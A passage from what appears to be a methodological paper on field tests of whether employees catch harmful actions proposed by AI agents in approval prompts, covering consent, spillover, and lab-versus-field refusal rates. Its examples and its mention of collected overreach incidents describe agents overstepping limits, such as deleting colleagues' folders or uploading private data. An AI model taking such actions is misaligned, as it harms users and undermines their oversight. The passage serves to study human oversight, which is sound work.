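Consent is easier to obtain for a long study than for a short one. Employees could agree at the start that the software will occasionally show them test prompts over the next six months, and most would probably not be thinking about it by the third month. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) used a related approach for cookie banners in *Designing Consent*. Volunteers downloaded a browser extension that randomly varied the banners they saw, and putting options behind extra clicks strongly affected their choices. Unlike those volunteers, employees may find it hard to say no to their employer, so the company should let them decline without giving a reason and shouldn't show managers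 anyone's individual results.

The software must also intercept everything that follows from the click, as in a laboratory. It must keep the test prompt out of the agent's own record of the conversation, where the prompt could affect later actions. If a user clicks "always allow", the software must discard the new rule so that the test doesn't weaken the user's real protection.

The software should explain the test within seconds, even though this makes people more alert to later prompts. Otherwise, a user who believes the agent has deleted a colleague's folder may email the colleague or spend an hour trying to restore the folder.

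Test prompts could damage trust in the agent, because a user may remember that it proposed deleting the team's work but forget that the proposal was a test. They may then refuse more of its ordinary requests. To measure this effect, the company could leave a random group of employees without tests and compare how often the two groups refuse real, harmless actions. A more serious risk is that someone mistakes a real dangerous request for a test and approves it out of curiosity. The company should therefore tell employees from the start to refuse any dangerous request, even if they think it's a test.

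Staff will also warn one another about the tests. Suppose people who haven't heard about the tests catch 20% of them, while those who have catch 60%. If 30% of the staff have heard, the measured catch rate will be 32%. The company can reduce this effect by giving everyone their first test on the same morning, or by using many different tests so that a warning about folders doesn't help with invoices. When it compares two prompt designs, it can give everyone on a team the same design, because most warnings will pass between close colleagues.

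Warnings can be a nuisance, but they also protect people from real attacks. If the same malicious instruction reaches everyone's agent, an employee who spots it and tells the office prevents more harm than one who only refuses it, so a company might want to count reports as well as refusals.

A major limitation of test prompts is that they reach only people whose agents still ask for approval. If a quarter of sessions run without prompts and users catch 20% of harmful actions in the rest, they catch 15% overall, assuming harmful actions are equally common in both kinds of session.

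### Using the same items in both settings

A laboratory study and a field study are easiest to connect when both use the same test actions, with the same wording on the screen. The laboratory can then show how well people understand each action, and the field can show how often they refuse it. Suppose a company gets these results:

| Harmful action | Foresaw the harm in the laboratory | Refused in the laboratory | Refused in ordinary use |
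|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the shared "Old drafts" folder | 70% | 60% | 25% |
| Send the auditor raw invoice rows | 35% | 30% | 12% |
| Run a script that uploads private data | 20% | 15% | 6% |

If people refuse each action about 40% as often in ordinary use as in the laboratory, and the actions rank in the same order of difficulty, laboratory results would overstate the catch rate but still show which actions people miss most. If a new prompt raised laboratory refusals of the script from 15% to 45%, the company could expect a real improvement at work, though it should check with a few field tests.

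If people refused to send the invoice rows only 2% of the time in ordinary use, while the other figures stayed the same, something about that action would be harder to judge at work than in the laboratory. The user may have told the agent several hours earlier to send only totals, whereas laboratory participants read that instruction ten minutes before the prompt. The researchers could test this explanation by lengthening the delay in the laboratory.

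The comparison requires similar people in both settings. If the laboratory participants are students and the field participants are engineers, a difference in refusals may have nothing to do with the setting. A company can make the groups similar by randomly choosing which employees take part in a laboratory session and which receive test prompts at work. Both settings must also include the harmless version of each action.

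Asking people a few questions in the field can help explain the remaining gap. Akhawe and Felt suggest following a real warning with a short survey that also asks about other browser topics, to hide its purpose. After a test prompt, and before explaining it, the software could ask a few randomly chosen people, "What did you expect this to change?" If 65% correctly describe the loss of their colleagues' files but only 25% refused the deletion, most of those who approved it could understand it when asked. The company would then do better to find out why they didn't read the prompt, or didn't object, than to rewrite it.

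Field data can also supply actions for laboratory tests, making the tests more typical of what agents really do. Researchers could use invented names and files to rebuild some of the incidents collected by Zhong and colleagues, or real overreach like the 52 cases from Anthropic's staff. They should include actions that people discovered only afterwards, because a set of only refused actions would contain mostly dangers that someone had already spotted.
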